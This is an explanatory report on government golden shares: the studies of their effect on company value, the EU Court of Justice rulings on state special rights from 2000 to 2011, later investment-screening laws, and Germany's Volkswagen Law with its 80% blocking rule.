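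An effect that large is somewhat suspicious. Investors should have known about the golden share from the sale documents, so its cost should mostly have lowered the initial price rather than later returns. Investors may have underestimated the cost at first, but golden shares may also have been more common in companies that did worse for other reasons.

Bortolotti and Faccio (2006), in *Reluctant privatization*, found that companies with golden shares were not valued lower than their peers. They paired 141 privatised companies in developed countries with 141 private ones, matched where possible by country, industry and size, and compared the ratio of each company's market value to the book value of its assets between 1996 and 2000. Companies in which the state held more of the votes generally had higher ratios.

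This does not mean the state ran companies well. Bortolotti and Faccio found that 14.3% of the privatised companies still under government control received a bailout during the period, compared with 6.5% of the more fully privatised ones. Investors may therefore have valued the prospect of public money, in which case shareholders benefited partly at taxpayers' expense.

Oxera's case studies were inconclusive. It compared six companies that had special rights with similar businesses that did not, and four of the six tended to do worse, especially in operating measures such as output per employee. The other two, the Portuguese cement maker Cimpor and BAA, did better. BAA's output per employee averaged €227,000 between 1995 and 2002, against €125,000 at the airport operators it was compared with, while its return on capital was about the same. But many of those operators were still partly state-owned,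 so they are a poor guide to how BAA would have done without its special share.

Oxera also looked at share prices around the dates when governments or courts moved against special rights. BAA's shares rose slightly, relative to what the market would predict, around the 2003 court ruling and again when the government announced it would give up its share. Both gains had more or less disappeared 20 trading days later. The effect was probably small because investors had long expected the changes. Cimpor's shares, by contrast, rose significantly in 2000 on a takeover bid that depended on the government abolishing its special rights.

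The gains were clearer after the 1995 expiries. Buyers paid significant premiums for the electricity and water companies, and shares in other companies in the two industries rose too. Oxera thought investors might expect takeovers to make the industries more efficient. Investors may equally have hoped for a similarly generous offer for the next company, and the rise in share prices would fit either explanation.

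### Why cause is hard to establish

Governments are more likely to hold golden shares in some industries than in others. In *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008), 85% of the privatised utilities with available information had golden shares, compared with 38% of the financial and property companies. Regulators limit what many utilities can earn, so comparing companies with and without golden shares partly means comparing regulated businesses with unregulated ones. Matching companies by industry helps, but two utilities can still differ in how much the state cares about them and how likely it is to rescue them.

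Governments also choose when to give up their special shares. Ridley waived Jaguar's when he knew that large carmakers were interested in the company, so any rise in its share price would have reflected both the waiver and their interest. The electricity companies' special shares avoid this problem because ministers had fixed their expiry dates in 1990. But investors could then allow for the change years in advance, so the 1995 expiry is better evidence about takeovers than about the full cost to shareholders.

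None of these studies measures the benefits of protection. Oxera did not assess the wider social costs and benefits in detail, and share prices and profits would not reflect, for example, the value to the public of keeping two competing electricity generators. Lang did not have to estimate that value before he refused, and the studies do not show whether it justified losing a premium of £1.8 billion.

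## The EU Court of Justice's test for state special rights

When Ian Lang kept the special share in National Power in 1996, he did not have to show that a bidder posed any specific threat. From 2000 onwards, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such discretion usually breaks EU law. The cases rest on the free movement of capital, a Treaty ban on restricting investment between member states or between them and the rest of the world. In 1997 the European Commission, which enforces the Treaty, published its view of how the ban applied to vetoes over investment, and it then took a series of governments to court. Of the seven governments whose cases appear below, only Belgium's won.

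### How the Court reasons

The Court must find that the state is responsible for the restriction. Laws and decrees plainly qualify. A special share in a company's articles is less obvious, so the Court looks at how the share got there. The Dutch government argued that its special shares in the telephone company KPN and the postal company TPG were not state measures. The Court disagreed in *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2006), because the state had decided to put the shares in the articles when it privatised the business.

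The Court then considers whether the measure could deter investors from other member states. In *Commission v France* (2002), France pointed out that its rules for the oil company Elf-Aquitaine treated French and foreign investors alike. The Court rejected that defence because the Treaty's ban also covers non-discriminatory rules that are liable to put investors in other member states off buying the shares.

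In the Dutch case the judges explained this effect separately for two kinds of investor. Someone who buys 30% of Merrow, the hypothetical ferry company, to help run it has less influence than usual if a minister can veto mergers and ship sales. Someone who buys a few shares purely as an investment loses the bid premium if the minister refuses a merger. The Commission doesn't have to prove that any investor actually stayed away. When Portugal argued that foreigners already owned many shares in the energy company GALP, the European Court of Justice replied that Portugal's special rights might still have deterred others (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 10 November 2011*, 2011).

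A restriction can still be lawful if it serves a public interest that the European Court of Justice accepts. The Treaty names public policy and public security. The Court adds other "overriding requirements of the general interest", but only for rules that apply to everyone. Accepted interests include energy supply and telephone services in a crisis, and a universal postal service. When Portugal relied on the state's own finances in 2002, the Court held that economic grounds of that kind can never justify a restriction. A government that relies on public security must point to a real and serious danger to one of society's fundamental interests, so general unease about foreign owners isn't enough.

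The measure must also be proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim and goes no further than the aim requires. Governments with a legitimate aim usually lost on this requirement. If investors need prior approval, the criteria must be objective, non-discriminatory and known beforehand, and anyone affected must be able to challenge a refusal. An effective challenge depends on clear criteria, because a judge can hardly tell whether a minister has misused a power to refuse "in the national interest" if the law does not limit what that interest might be.

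### The cases from 2000 to 2011

Italy's case was the first and the least informative. According to the European Court of Justice, it concerned the treasury minister's powers in privatised companies and decrees covering the energy group ENI and Telecom Italia. Agence Europe's *Italy asserts having ended the Treasury Minister's "special powers"* (2000) reported that these powers included a veto over acquisitions and that Italy told the Court it had already ended them. The Court ruled against Italy in May 2000.

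According to the law firm WilmerHale (2002), Portugal limited foreigners' combined stake in a privatised company to 25% and required any investor to get government approval to go above 10%. The rules applied to banks, insurers, and energy and transport companies. The limit on foreigners was openly discriminatory, so the Court easily found it unlawful.

| Case | Right at issue | Main defence | Result |
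|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2000 (ENI, Telecom Italia) | Treasury minister's special powers, including a veto over acquisitions | Italy had ended the powers | Unlawful |
| Portugal, 2002 (privatised companies generally) | 25% limit on foreign ownership; approval for stakes above 10% | The state's financial interests | Unlawful |
| France, 2002 (Elf-Aquitaine) | Approval for stakes above 10%, 20% and 33.3%; veto over transferring or pledging stakes in four subsidiaries | Oil supply in a crisis | Unlawful: no criteria |
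| Belgium, 2002 (SNTC, Distrigaz) | Power to oppose sales of pipelines and some board decisions | Gas supply in a crisis | Lawful |
| Spain, 2003 (Repsol, Telefónica, Endesa, Argentaria, Tabacalera) | Approval for mergers, winding-up and major disposals | Public security and continuity of services | Unlawful: no clear criteria; no accepted aim for the bank or the tobacco company |
| United Kingdom, 2003 (BAA) | 15% ownership ceiling; consent to selling airports and winding-up | Ordinary company law | Unlawful: no justification offered |
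| Netherlands, 2006 (KPN, TPG) | Approval for mergers, share issues, charter changes and other decisions | Not a state measure; universal postal service (TPG only) | Unlawful: too broad, no criteria |
| Portugal, 2011 (GALP) | Veto over major resolutions; power to appoint the chairman | Private agreement; energy supply | Unlawful: no criteria |

### Why Belgium won

In 1994, the Belgian government gave itself by decree a golden share in SNTC, which owned the country's main energy pipelines, and another in Distrigaz, which owned gas pipelines and storage. The contested rights did not restrict who could own the companies. A foreign group could have bought all the other shares in Distrigaz without breaching them, and the energy minister could have intervened only if the group then tried to dispose of the pipelines or took decisions that put gas supplies at risk.

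The minister could oppose a sale of the pipelines, their use as security for a loan, or a change in their purpose. The company had to notify the minister of any such plan but did not need permission, and the minister then had 21 days to object.

The minister could also annul certain board decisions. Two government representatives sat on each board without a vote. If they thought a decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within eight more working days. So if the company had properly invited the representatives to the meeting, the board would know within 12 working days whether its decision stood.

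In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Belgium* (2002), the judges first noted that the company could make decisions without the government's approval. The government could oppose a decision, but it had to take the initiative and meet strict deadlines. If a Belgian minister did nothing, the transaction went ahead, whereas under most of Rolls-Royce's protected articles a minister's silence counts as a refusal.

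The judges also stressed that the powers covered only strategic assets and specific management decisions about them. The minister could intervene only if energy policy was at risk, had to give formal reasons, and was subject to effective court review. Belgium told the Court that companies could appeal cheaply to the Conseil d'État, its highest administrative court, and ask for an interim order while they waited.

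The Commission suggested that long-term supply contracts or a licensing system would restrict investors less. The Court was not convinced that either would let the government react quickly enough in a crisis. Detailed rules on what gas companies had to do might even be more restrictive, because they would apply all the time and not just when a problem arose.

Belgium was somewhat lucky in how the Commission argued the case. The parts of the decrees that the judgment quotes do not mention a duty to give reasons, and the judges relied on Belgium's own assurance on this point, which the Commission had not contradicted. "National interest in the energy sector" is also not a very precise criterion. The narrow scope of the powers probably helped Belgium more than the precision of the wording.

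### France's open-ended approval

The French minister's power over Elf applied much earlier, when an investor bought shares. Any investor, acting alone or with others, needed the minister's approval to go above 10%, 20% or a third of the capital or votes. An approved investor needed new approval if its control changed or it began acting with another investor.

France said it needed this power because, in a major crisis, it would have to requisition Elf's crude oil reserves abroad, which it could do only if the company's headquarters stayed in France. The Court accepted that securing oil supplies was a legitimate aim. But the decree's only condition was a general reference to protecting the national interest, so investors had "no indication whatever" of when the minister would approve or refuse. The Court thought such wide discretion could stop capital from moving altogether.

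The second French power resembled Belgium's much more closely. The minister could oppose a decision to transfer or pledge the majority stakes in four named subsidiaries, including Elf-Gabon and Elf-Congo. As in Belgium, the list of assets was closed and the minister acted after the decision. The power also failed the Court's test, because nothing limited the minister's reasons for objecting. A veto therefore doesn't pass just because it comes after the decision or covers only particular assets.

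Before the case reached the Court, France had offered to amend the decree to require approval only where a larger shareholding "might threaten to disrupt" petroleum supplies. The Commission thought this inadequate and sued, and the Court ruled on the unamended decree. The amended version would have made the case closer, though the minister would still have been vetting shareholders rather than protecting oil supplies.

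Suppose a government held Merrow's special share and wanted to protect the islands' winter sailings. A right to approve anyone buying more than 10% of the company would probably fail the Court's test. Following the Belgian model, the government could instead list the two ships that can sail in winter and give the minister 21 days to object to their sale. The minister would have to explain in writing why the sale endangered the service, and a court could review the explanation. Even then, the government would have to persuade the judges that the crossings mattered enough to justify the restriction.

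### Spain and the Advocate General

Spain's case shows that even lawyers at the Court were unsure which special rights were lawful. A 1995 Spanish law required government approval for mergers, winding-up and major disposals at five privatised groups. Advocate General Dámaso Ruiz-Jarabo, whose job was to propose an outcome to the judges, thought Spain should win. According to the European Court of Justice's *The Advocate General proposes that the Court of Justice should dismiss* (2003), he saw close similarities with Belgium's case, including a short deadline for the government to act and review by the courts. The Spanish powers were also temporary.

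He also had a more fundamental objection. The Treaty does not affect each country's system of property ownership, and he thought this allowed governments to keep special rights in companies unless they used them to discriminate without justification. On that view, most golden shares would be lawful. The Court had already rejected the property argument in 2002 and kept to that position.

The European Court of Justice's *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003) explains why the Court ruled against Spain. The Court accepted no public interest in controlling the bank Argentaria or the tobacco company Tabacalera, because they did not exist to provide public services. It did accept that oil, electricity and telephone services might need protection in a crisis. But Spain required advance approval for fundamental company decisions, and investors could not know when it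 would refuse. Court review didn't help much, because the law gave judges no precise criteria to apply. The ten-year limit didn't make the rules acceptable either, because they were still a restriction, even if a temporary one.

### Britain's company-law defence

Britain argued that BAA's special share did not restrict the movement of capital, and it offered no public-interest justification for the share.

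The European Court of Justice's *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland* (2003) sets out the United Kingdom's case, which started from the fact that British companies may issue several classes of share with different rights. The United Kingdom argued that non-voting shares were common and that BAA's special share was simply another class. It said that BAA's articles of association were not legislation, and that a state could do business under private law on the same terms as anyone else. It also argued that nothing in EU law obliged a company to offer investors control.

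Britain also denied that the articles kept anyone out of the market. It argued that the 15% ceiling defined the kind of shares BAA was selling and did not require any particular investor to ask for permission. It also argued that BAA had no duty to sell its airports, so a would-be buyer of Gatwick could not complain about losing access to it.

Finally, Britain argued that if investors could use the Treaty to challenge BAA's special share, they could challenge any class of shares with greater voting rights than another. Ordinary shareholders could then try to renegotiate rights they had known about when they bought their shares.

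The Court replied that the articles affected the position of anyone acquiring a stake, and so could deter investors in other countries. It also denied that the articles resulted from the normal operation of company law. The Airports Act 1986 had required the transport secretary to approve BAA's articles, so the state had acted as a public authority. Britain had expressly declined to justify the restrictions, so the Court ruled against it without considering any justification.

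With this answer, the judges avoided the warning without quite refuting it. They relied on the minister's part in approving BAA's articles, which has no equivalent in most companies with several share classes. They did not say that a 15% ceiling would be unlawful if BAA's private founders had chosen it.

Britain refused to offer a justification, even though the company owned Heathrow. The Advocate General had found that the minister's powers met none of the criteria that Belgium's had satisfied, because they were subject to no conditions or judicial review, so a fallback argument would probably have failed. Winning on company law, by contrast, would have protected the other British special shares as well.

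The Independent reported that the Department for Transport would comply with the judgment and called its implications "quite wide". A BAA spokeswoman doubted that the company would become a takeover target, since it was heavily regulated and had £8.4 billion to invest. Three years later a group led by Ferrovial, a Spanish construction company, bought BAA. Britain has since left the EU and is no longer bound by the Treaty, so the special share that ministers obtained in Royal Mail did not have to pass this test.

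### When ordinary company law is not enough

After the BAA ruling, it seemed that a state might be allowed to hold special rights if it used only powers that any company founder has, rather than a special Act of Parliament. The Dutch special shares came close to this. The Dutch civil code lets a company's articles give certain shares special rights of control, and the state added such a share when it partly privatised the national post and telephone company in 1994–95. When that company split in 1998, the state received a special share in each of the two new companies.

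The Court still treated these as state measures, without pointing to an equivalent of the Airports Act.

The Dutch government had also promised not to use its shares against hostile takeovers, and to use the TPG share only to protect the postal service or its own interests as a large shareholder. But the articles gave the state much wider powers, including approval of mergers, share issues and charter changes. The Court's findings do not mention the promise. The Court held that the state's rights in TPG were not limited to the company's work as universal postal provider, that no precise criteria governed their use, and that the state did not have to give reasons.

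Portugal tried a different form of the private-law argument in the GALP case. It held only 8% of the company, through state-owned bodies. One of them, the bank Caixa Geral de Depósitos, had signed an agreement with other large shareholders that let it name GALP's chairman, whose vote was needed for many strategic decisions. Portugal argued that the agreement was a private contract.

The Court treated the bank, which the state wholly owned, as the state itself. It noted that Portuguese company law forbids attaching the right to appoint directors to a class of shares, so the government had given itself a power that a private founder could not have had. The judges added that a law may give minority shareholders a right to appoint a director, but only if the right is open to all shareholders and not just the state.

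### Portugal Telecom and the value of a late ruling

In the summer of 2010, Portugal used a golden share that the Court was about to rule on. Telefónica of Spain had offered €7.15 billion for Portugal Telecom's stake in Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile phone company. The government asked state-owned shareholders to vote against the sale, but 74% of the votes were in favour, according to *An Iberian falling out*. *Portugal blocks Telefonica bid for Vivo* (Hatton, 2010) reported that the government blocked the sale after shareholders approved it on 30 June.

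Eight days after the veto, the European Court of Justice (2010) found that Portugal's golden shares in the company were an unjustified restriction on capital. The ruling did not by itself clear the sale. According to RTTNews' *EU Court Rules Portuguese Government's Golden Share In Portugal Telecom Illegal*, if Portugal failed to comply within about three months, the Commission would have to bring another case, which could lead to daily fines. *An Iberian falling out* put the likely delay at two years, but Telefónica had set a deadline of 16 July.

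The companies agreed on a sale at €7.5 billion before the end of the month, and this time the government did not block it. The price was €350 million higher than before the unlawful veto, although Telefónica might have paid more anyway. A government that expects to lose in court can still gain from using a golden share, because bidders need an answer within weeks and the case against Portugal had taken two and a half years.

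### A special share held by private trustees

Suppose that Merrow was never state-owned and its founders gave the special share to a trust to protect the winter sailings. The trustees can veto a merger without publishing criteria or giving reasons. Under the reasoning in the BAA, Dutch and GALP cases, the share is not a state measure, even though it might put off an investor as much as a minister's veto would. The state did not demand the share, approve the articles or appoint the trustees, and company law allows any founder to make the same arrangement.

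Small changes to these facts could produce a different answer. If a minister chose the trustees, a court could treat the trust's rights as the state's, as the Court of Justice did with the Portuguese bank. If the government required Merrow to create the share as a condition of a ferry contract or a merger approval, the Dutch ruling suggests that the state's decision would matter more than who held the share. A law that let only this trust hold such a share would raise the same problem as Portugal's special exemption from its company code.

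Some lawyers argue that the Treaty binds private parties directly, even when the state plays no role. Its text bans all restrictions on capital movements and does not say who must impose them. The Court has applied other freedoms to private bodies. In *Bosman* (1995) it struck down football's transfer rules, and in *Angonese* (2000) it applied the free movement of workers to a private bank's language requirement for job applicants. In 2007, Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro proposed in *Viking*, a case about a trade union's action against a ferry company, that the freedoms should cover private conduct that creates an obstacle people can't reasonably get around. On this view, the test is the effect on investors, and a trust's veto can deter them as much as a minister's.

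Others think that applying this test to private agreements would turn a limit on government into a general code for those agreements. The Treaty's main justifications, such as public security, apply to governments but rarely to founders. Competition law already deals with private market power. It would also be strange to ask founders to prove that their voting arrangements are proportionate when the law lets them refuse to sell any shares at all.

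The Court has not settled the point for capital, but the case against applying the Treaty to a single trust seems stronger. A footballer could not avoid the transfer rules without leaving the professional game, whereas an investor who dislikes Merrow's special share can buy shares in another company. The Treaty might therefore not apply to the trust even under Maduro's test. This would be less clear if a whole industry adopted the same restriction, or if a stock exchange required it.

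Founders who hold private golden shares thus avoid much of the scrutiny that the Court applies to governments. They have more freedom, but nobody forces them to adopt the features that made Belgium's powers predictable, such as deadlines, listed grounds and written reasons. Investors who want these protections have to ask for them before they buy.

### From golden shares to screening laws

Some governments complied quickly. France gave up its golden share in Elf, by then part of TotalFinaElf, in October 2002, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *France relinquishes state share in TotalFinaElf* (2002). Portugal took longer. In July 2011 it abolished its special rights in Portugal Telecom, GALP and the electricity company EDP, as its international lenders required, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The Court ruled on GALP four months later.

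Italy tried to make its powers lawful by writing criteria for their use, but in March 2009 the Court found that these also broke EU law. That November, the European Commission reminded Italy to comply (*Free movement of capital*, 2009). The Commission later referred Italy to the Court again over powers in the articles of companies including Enel, Eni, Telecom Italia and Finmeccanica, according to FIRSTonline's *Investimenti, Italia deferita dalla Commissione europea alla Corte di giustizia Ue*.

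In 2012 Italy replaced these company-by-company rights with a general law known as the "golden power". The government can veto or attach conditions to certain purchases and corporate decisions involving strategic assets. As under Britain's 2021 Act, it does not need to hold shares in the company to do so. The law originally covered defence, national security, energy, transport and communications, and Italy extended it to banking and insurance in 2020.

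The Court's test also applies to a statute of this kind. The statute is obviously a state measure, so the remaining questions are its effects and justification. In *Xella Magyarország* (2023), Hungary had used its screening law to stop a Hungarian company with foreign owners from buying a quarry business, saying it wanted to protect supplies of gravel, sand and clay for local construction. The Court held that protecting these supplies was not a fundamental interest of society comparable to energy supply, and that the veto breached freedom of establishment, the Treaty's related right to set up and run businesses in other member states.

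The biggest recent dispute began in November 2024, when the Italian bank UniCredit offered about €10 billion in its own shares for another Italian bank, Banco BPM. The government cleared the bid the following April under its golden power, but with conditions. UniCredit had to stop nearly all its business in Russia within nine months, maintain lending in Italy relative to deposits for five years, and preserve investment in Italian securities by Anima, Banco BPM's fund manager.

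A court in Rome annulled some of the conditions in July 2025 but upheld the demand that UniCredit leave Russia. The Commission then told Italy that the decree might breach EU merger law. UniCredit withdrew its offer on 22 July and blamed the uncertainty over the golden power. As with Telefónica, judicial review came too late to help the bidder much.

The conditions also show why the public-interest ground matters. Reducing a bank's exposure to Russia is clearly linked to security, but maintaining domestic lending looks more like economic policy, which is harder to defend under the Court's case law. In November 2025 the Commission opened proceedings against Italy over the use of its golden power in banking, citing both the free movement of capital and the European Central Bank's supervisory role.

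The EU has meanwhile moved from allowing investment screening to requiring it. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a regulation under which every member state must screen foreign investment in a common set of sensitive sectors, including military goods, semiconductors and artificial intelligence. The regulation also covers purchases made through an EU company that a foreign investor controls, closing the gap that Hungary's case had exposed. Governments will have 18 months to prepare once the regulation enters into force, so the new duties cannot apply before mid-2027.

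## The Volkswagen Law and the 20 per cent blocking minority

Germany's Volkswagen Law of 1960 gave two governments a veto over the carmaker without creating a special share. Parliament changed the voting rules for the whole company, so that anyone with a fifth of the votes could block a major decision. The state of Lower Saxony, home to Volkswagen's headquarters, has kept a stake of about that size ever since. The European Commission sued Germany over the law twice, winning the first case and losing the second.

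### A factory without a clear owner

The law grew out of a dispute about who owned Volkswagen. Adamski (2003), in *Das Volkswagen-Gesetz und die Rechtsprechung des Europäischen Gerichtshofs*, explains that the German Labour Front, a Nazi organisation, financed the factory partly with property it had taken from the trade unions. The Allies dissolved the Labour Front after the war without liquidating it, which left the company's ownership unclear. In 1949 the British military government handed control to the new West German state, which asked Lower Saxony to manage the company on its behalf. During the 1950s the federal and Lower Saxony governments argued over who owned the company.

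The West German federal government and the state of Lower Saxony settled their competing claims to Volkswagen in 1959. Each would take 20% of the shares, and the other 60% would be sold to the public in small lots. The proceeds, along with the governments' own dividends, would go to a new foundation for scientific research. The contract also required the company's articles to set a threshold of more than 80% for major resolutions and give each government two board seats. According to Hamilton (2013), in *European Court of Justice Rejects European Commission Action against Germany*, workers and unions gave up their own claim in return for protection against any large shareholder gaining control. Parliament put these terms into law in July 1960 and added a limit on votes.

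### The voting cap, the 80% rule and the board seats

The Volkswagen Law capped every shareholder at 20% of the votes, however many shares they owned. It also barred anyone from casting more than 20% of the votes at a meeting on behalf of others, so nobody could get around the cap by collecting proxies.

The 80% rule required Volkswagen to obtain more than 80% of the capital represented at the meeting for resolutions that normally need 75% under German company law. Schmid and Buhr give mergers and the dissolution of the company as examples.

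The law also let the federal government and Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board, which hires and oversees the managers. Each kept this right as long as it owned any shares. Ordinary company law would have let them appoint at most three members between them.

These provisions were much stronger together than separately. Suppose one investor had bought the 60% that the governments sold. The cap would have reduced its votes from 60 to 20, against 40 for the two governments, so it would have lost a vote on even an ordinary resolution. Without the cap it would have won by 60 to 40, although either government could still have used the 80% rule to stop a merger. The board seats gave both governments a say in decisions not put to shareholders.

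After the federal government sold its shares, the same investor would have had 20 votes against Lower Saxony's 20, and the remaining small shareholders would have decided ordinary resolutions.

Another clause requires two thirds of the supervisory board to approve building or moving a plant. The Commission did not challenge it, and it matters a good deal to Volkswagen's workers, who elect half of the board.

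### Why five percentage points matter

During the years of the court cases, Lower Saxony held 20.2% of the votes. Under the usual 75% rule, blocking a resolution takes more than a quarter of the votes represented, so the state could do so only if turnout was below 80.8%. Under the 80% rule it needed just a fifth, which it had even if every shareholder voted.

| Turnout | Lower Saxony's share of the votes represented | Can it block under the 75% rule? | Can it block under the 80% rule? |
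|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28.9% | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 25.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 22.4% | No | Yes |
| 100% | 20.2% | No | Yes |

The words "more than" also matter because the two governments started with exactly 20% each. If the rule had required only 80%, the other shareholders could have outvoted either government at full turnout, since they would have held exactly 80% between them.

When small investors owned most of Volkswagen, many of them probably didn't vote, so a 20% holder could usually have blocked major resolutions under the ordinary rule too. The 80% rule became far more important once a few large investors, who nearly always vote, had bought most of the shares.

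Lower Saxony's stake leaves little room for dilution. If Volkswagen issued new voting shares equal to 1% of the existing ones and the state bought none, its stake would fall to 20.0%. But the 80% rule also covers share issues, because German law normally requires a 75% majority for them, so the state can block an issue that would dilute its stake.

### The 2007 judgment

The Commission sued in March 2005, arguing that the voting cap, the 80% rule and the board seats restricted the free movement of capital. Germany's defence relied heavily on the original settlement. Adamski reports that the government had already told the Commission that the law was a carefully balanced compromise among everyone with an interest in the company, that it did not favour public shareholders, and that the Court's golden share rulings therefore did not apply.

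That second argument had some force, because neither the cap nor the 80% rule named a government. Any investor could buy 20% and get the same veto, and the cap applied to Lower Saxony too. In *Commission v Germany* (C-112/05), the judges accepted that each provision, taken alone, might help or harm any shareholder. But they also looked at who held 20% when Parliament passed the law. According to the European Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007), the cap and the 80% rule together gave the two governments considerable influence for a smaller investment than general company law would require. That could deter investors from other member states.

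To justify the restriction, Germany argued that the law protected workers, jobs and minority shareholders from a single dominant owner. The judges said Germany had not explained why this protection required giving governments a strengthened and irremovable position in Volkswagen. They did not rule out that protecting workers could justify special rights, but it is hard to see what explanation would have satisfied them, since the law gave the vetoes to governments and did not limit their use to decisions that threatened jobs.

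### How the 80% rule survived

The Court condemned the board seats and the combination of the voting cap with the 80% rule. *The government wants to save a part of the “Volkswagen” law* (2008) reports that in January 2008 the German justice minister, Brigitte Zypries, presented plans that kept Lower Saxony's veto and the two-thirds vote on plants. The government's bill followed in September and repealed both the statutory board seats and the voting cap. According to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Überführung der Anteilsrechte* (2008), repealing the cap was enough because the judges had objected to how it worked together with the 80% rule. Parliament passed the bill before the end of the year.

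*Das VW Gesetz vor dem EuGH*, a paper by the Bundestag's researchers, interpreted the judgment more broadly. It concluded that a statute could no longer impose any of the three provisions, but that the company's articles could contain all of them except the voting cap, which German law bans in listed companies. Volkswagen's articles now let Lower Saxony appoint two supervisory board members as long as it holds at least 15% of the voting shares, so the state lost little from the repeal of its statutory right to board seats.

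The Commission also thought that Germany had to repeal all three. It formally asked Germany to comply, EUbusiness reported, and later went back to court to ask for fines. It wanted €282,725.10 a day, or about €103 million a year, from the new judgment until Germany complied. It also wanted a lump sum of €31,114.72 for each day since the 2007 judgment, which would have come to about €68 million.

Germany won that case, C-95/12, in October 2013. The European Court of Justice's *La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission* (2013) explains that the earlier judgment had found a breach only in the combination of the 80% rule and the voting cap, not in the 80% rule alone. Germany had therefore complied in full by repealing the cap. The Court reported that Advocate General Nils Wahl had reached the same conclusion in May.

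The Court was deciding whether Germany had complied with the 2007 judgment, not whether the 80% rule was lawful in itself. The rule survived because the 2007 judgment had not found it unlawful on its own. Ciechanowicz (2013) overstates the ruling in *Germany will uphold the veto over Volkswagen’s strategic decisions* by writing that the Court had found no breach of the free movement of capital.

A new case against the 80% rule alone would be closer than the Commission's first one. Any large shareholder can benefit from the rule, which helps Germany's case. An investor with 17% can block a major resolution at turnouts of up to 85%, compared with less than 68% under the usual rule. But the rule also guarantees Lower Saxony a veto with a stake that would not guarantee one at another German company, which is close to what the judges objected to in 2007.

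The Commission also complained that Volkswagen's articles contained a similar 80% clause. The judges refused to consider this, because the 2007 case had been only about the statute. The clause would preserve Lower Saxony's blocking minority even if Parliament repealed the law, because the other shareholders would need more than 80% to delete it from the articles. The clause may also be open to challenge under EU law because, as with the Dutch special shares, the state helped shape the articles. In 1959 the federal and Lower Saxony governments agreed by contract that the articles would include the 80% majority.

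### Porsche's attempt to take control

The carmaker Porsche, then much smaller than Volkswagen, began buying Volkswagen shares in 2005. It held 30.9% by the time of the 2007 judgment, according to the encyclopedia entry *Volkswagen Act*. The voting cap had limited it to 20% of the votes, so the judgment removed a serious obstacle.

On 26 October 2008 Porsche announced that it owned 42.6% of Volkswagen's voting shares and held cash-settled options on another 31.5%. It wanted to reach 75% in 2009 and then sign a domination agreement, a contract that lets a parent company give binding instructions to its subsidiary's managers. The agreement would also have made it easier for Porsche to use Volkswagen's cash to pay for the shares it was buying.

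The announcement showed that Porsche's shares and options came to 74.1% of Volkswagen. Lower Saxony was not going to sell its 20.2%, so less than 6% was left for everyone else. Investors who had bet on a fall in the price by selling borrowed shares had to buy them back, and for a short time they paid more than €1,000 a share.

At most German companies, 75% of the votes would have been enough to approve a domination agreement, whatever the turnout. Volkswagen required 80%, and Porsche would have had only 79.8% even if it had bought every share that Lower Saxony didn't own. It therefore needed either the state's consent or a change in the law, but Parliament was about to confirm the 80% rule.

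Debt stopped Porsche before it got as far as a vote. Porsche passed 50% in January 2009, but it had borrowed heavily, and the financial crisis made the debt difficult to refinance. Even if only Porsche and Lower Saxony had voted, Porsche's stake of about 51% would have given it about 72% of the votes cast, too few even under the 75% rule. The law probably made the debt problem worse, because lenders could not count on Porsche gaining access to Volkswagen's cash.

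Volkswagen then took over Porsche's car business instead, buying 49.9% in December 2009 and the rest in 2012. Porsche SE, the holding company that had bought the Volkswagen shares, kept them and now has 53.3% of the votes. The Porsche and Piëch families still control Porsche SE. The Volkswagen Law allowed it to acquire a majority, but prevented it from merging Volkswagen or signing a domination agreement without Lower Saxony's consent.

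### Plants and jobs, 2024–26

Lower Saxony's recent disputes with Volkswagen's managers have mostly taken place in the supervisory board, where the 80% rule doesn't apply. Employees' representatives hold ten of the 20 seats, so the state's two members can decide the result. If they join the employees in opposing a management plan, it loses by 12 to 8. If they vote with the other shareholders, the board splits evenly and the chair, who comes from the shareholders' side, can pass the plan with a second vote.

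The two-thirds rule on plants gives the employees a veto of their own, since seven of the 20 supervisory board members are enough to stop a decision. But the rule mentions only building and moving plants, not closing them, so the employees probably need Lower Saxony's support to block a simple closure.

In September 2024 Volkswagen's managers threatened plant closures and mass layoffs. The Volkswagen Works Council (2024) credited itself and the union IG Metall with averting both with a settlement just before Christmas that protected jobs until the end of 2030. The company still planned to cut more than 35,000 German jobs by then and reduce its capacity in the country by 734,000 vehicles, according to Manufacturing Today's *Volkswagen turns Osnabrück auto plant into a defense manufacturing plant*.

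In the summer of 2026, the managers proposed a new plan to double the job cuts, possibly close factories and spin off some divisions. The board rejected it in July. Lower Saxony's deputy premier, who sits on the board, said that closing plants was not a strategy for the future (Pravda's *Tvrdý odpor vo Volkswagene* (2026)).

The managers then considered taking the plan to a shareholder meeting instead, where employees have no vote. Reuters' *Can Volkswagen sidestep board opposition to push through its overhaul?* (2026) put Porsche SE's voting stake at 53.3%, Qatar's at 17%, Lower Saxony's at 20% and everyone else's at 9.7%. If Porsche SE and Qatar backed the plan with their combined 70.3%, Lower Saxony opposed it and nobody else voted, the plan would get about 78% of the votes cast. That would be enough under a 75% rule but not under the 80% rule.

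People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the managers might use Article 111 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act to get around the Volkswagen Law's 80% threshold. Article 111 lets managers put a proposal to shareholders against the supervisory board's wishes, requires three quarters of the votes cast, and does not allow a company's articles to set a higher threshold. Lower Saxony could answer that the 80% rule is in a statute as well as in the articles. The managers could reply that the Volkswagen Law raises the threshold only for resolutions measured by the capital represented, whereas the Article 111 majority is measured by votes cast. The sources thought a vote on carving out the passenger-car or components division was more likely to fall under the Volkswagen Law.

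The state government publicly warned the company not to circumvent the law (*Niedersachsen warnt VW vor Aushebeln der Mitbestimmung* (2026)). The supervisory board unanimously accepted most of the plan on the evening of 3 September, and ntv's *Weitere rund 50.000 Jobs sollen bei VW wegfallen* (2026) reported the approval the same day. No court therefore had to decide whether Article 111 would have worked. Both sides had reason to avoid a long lawsuit with an uncertain result.

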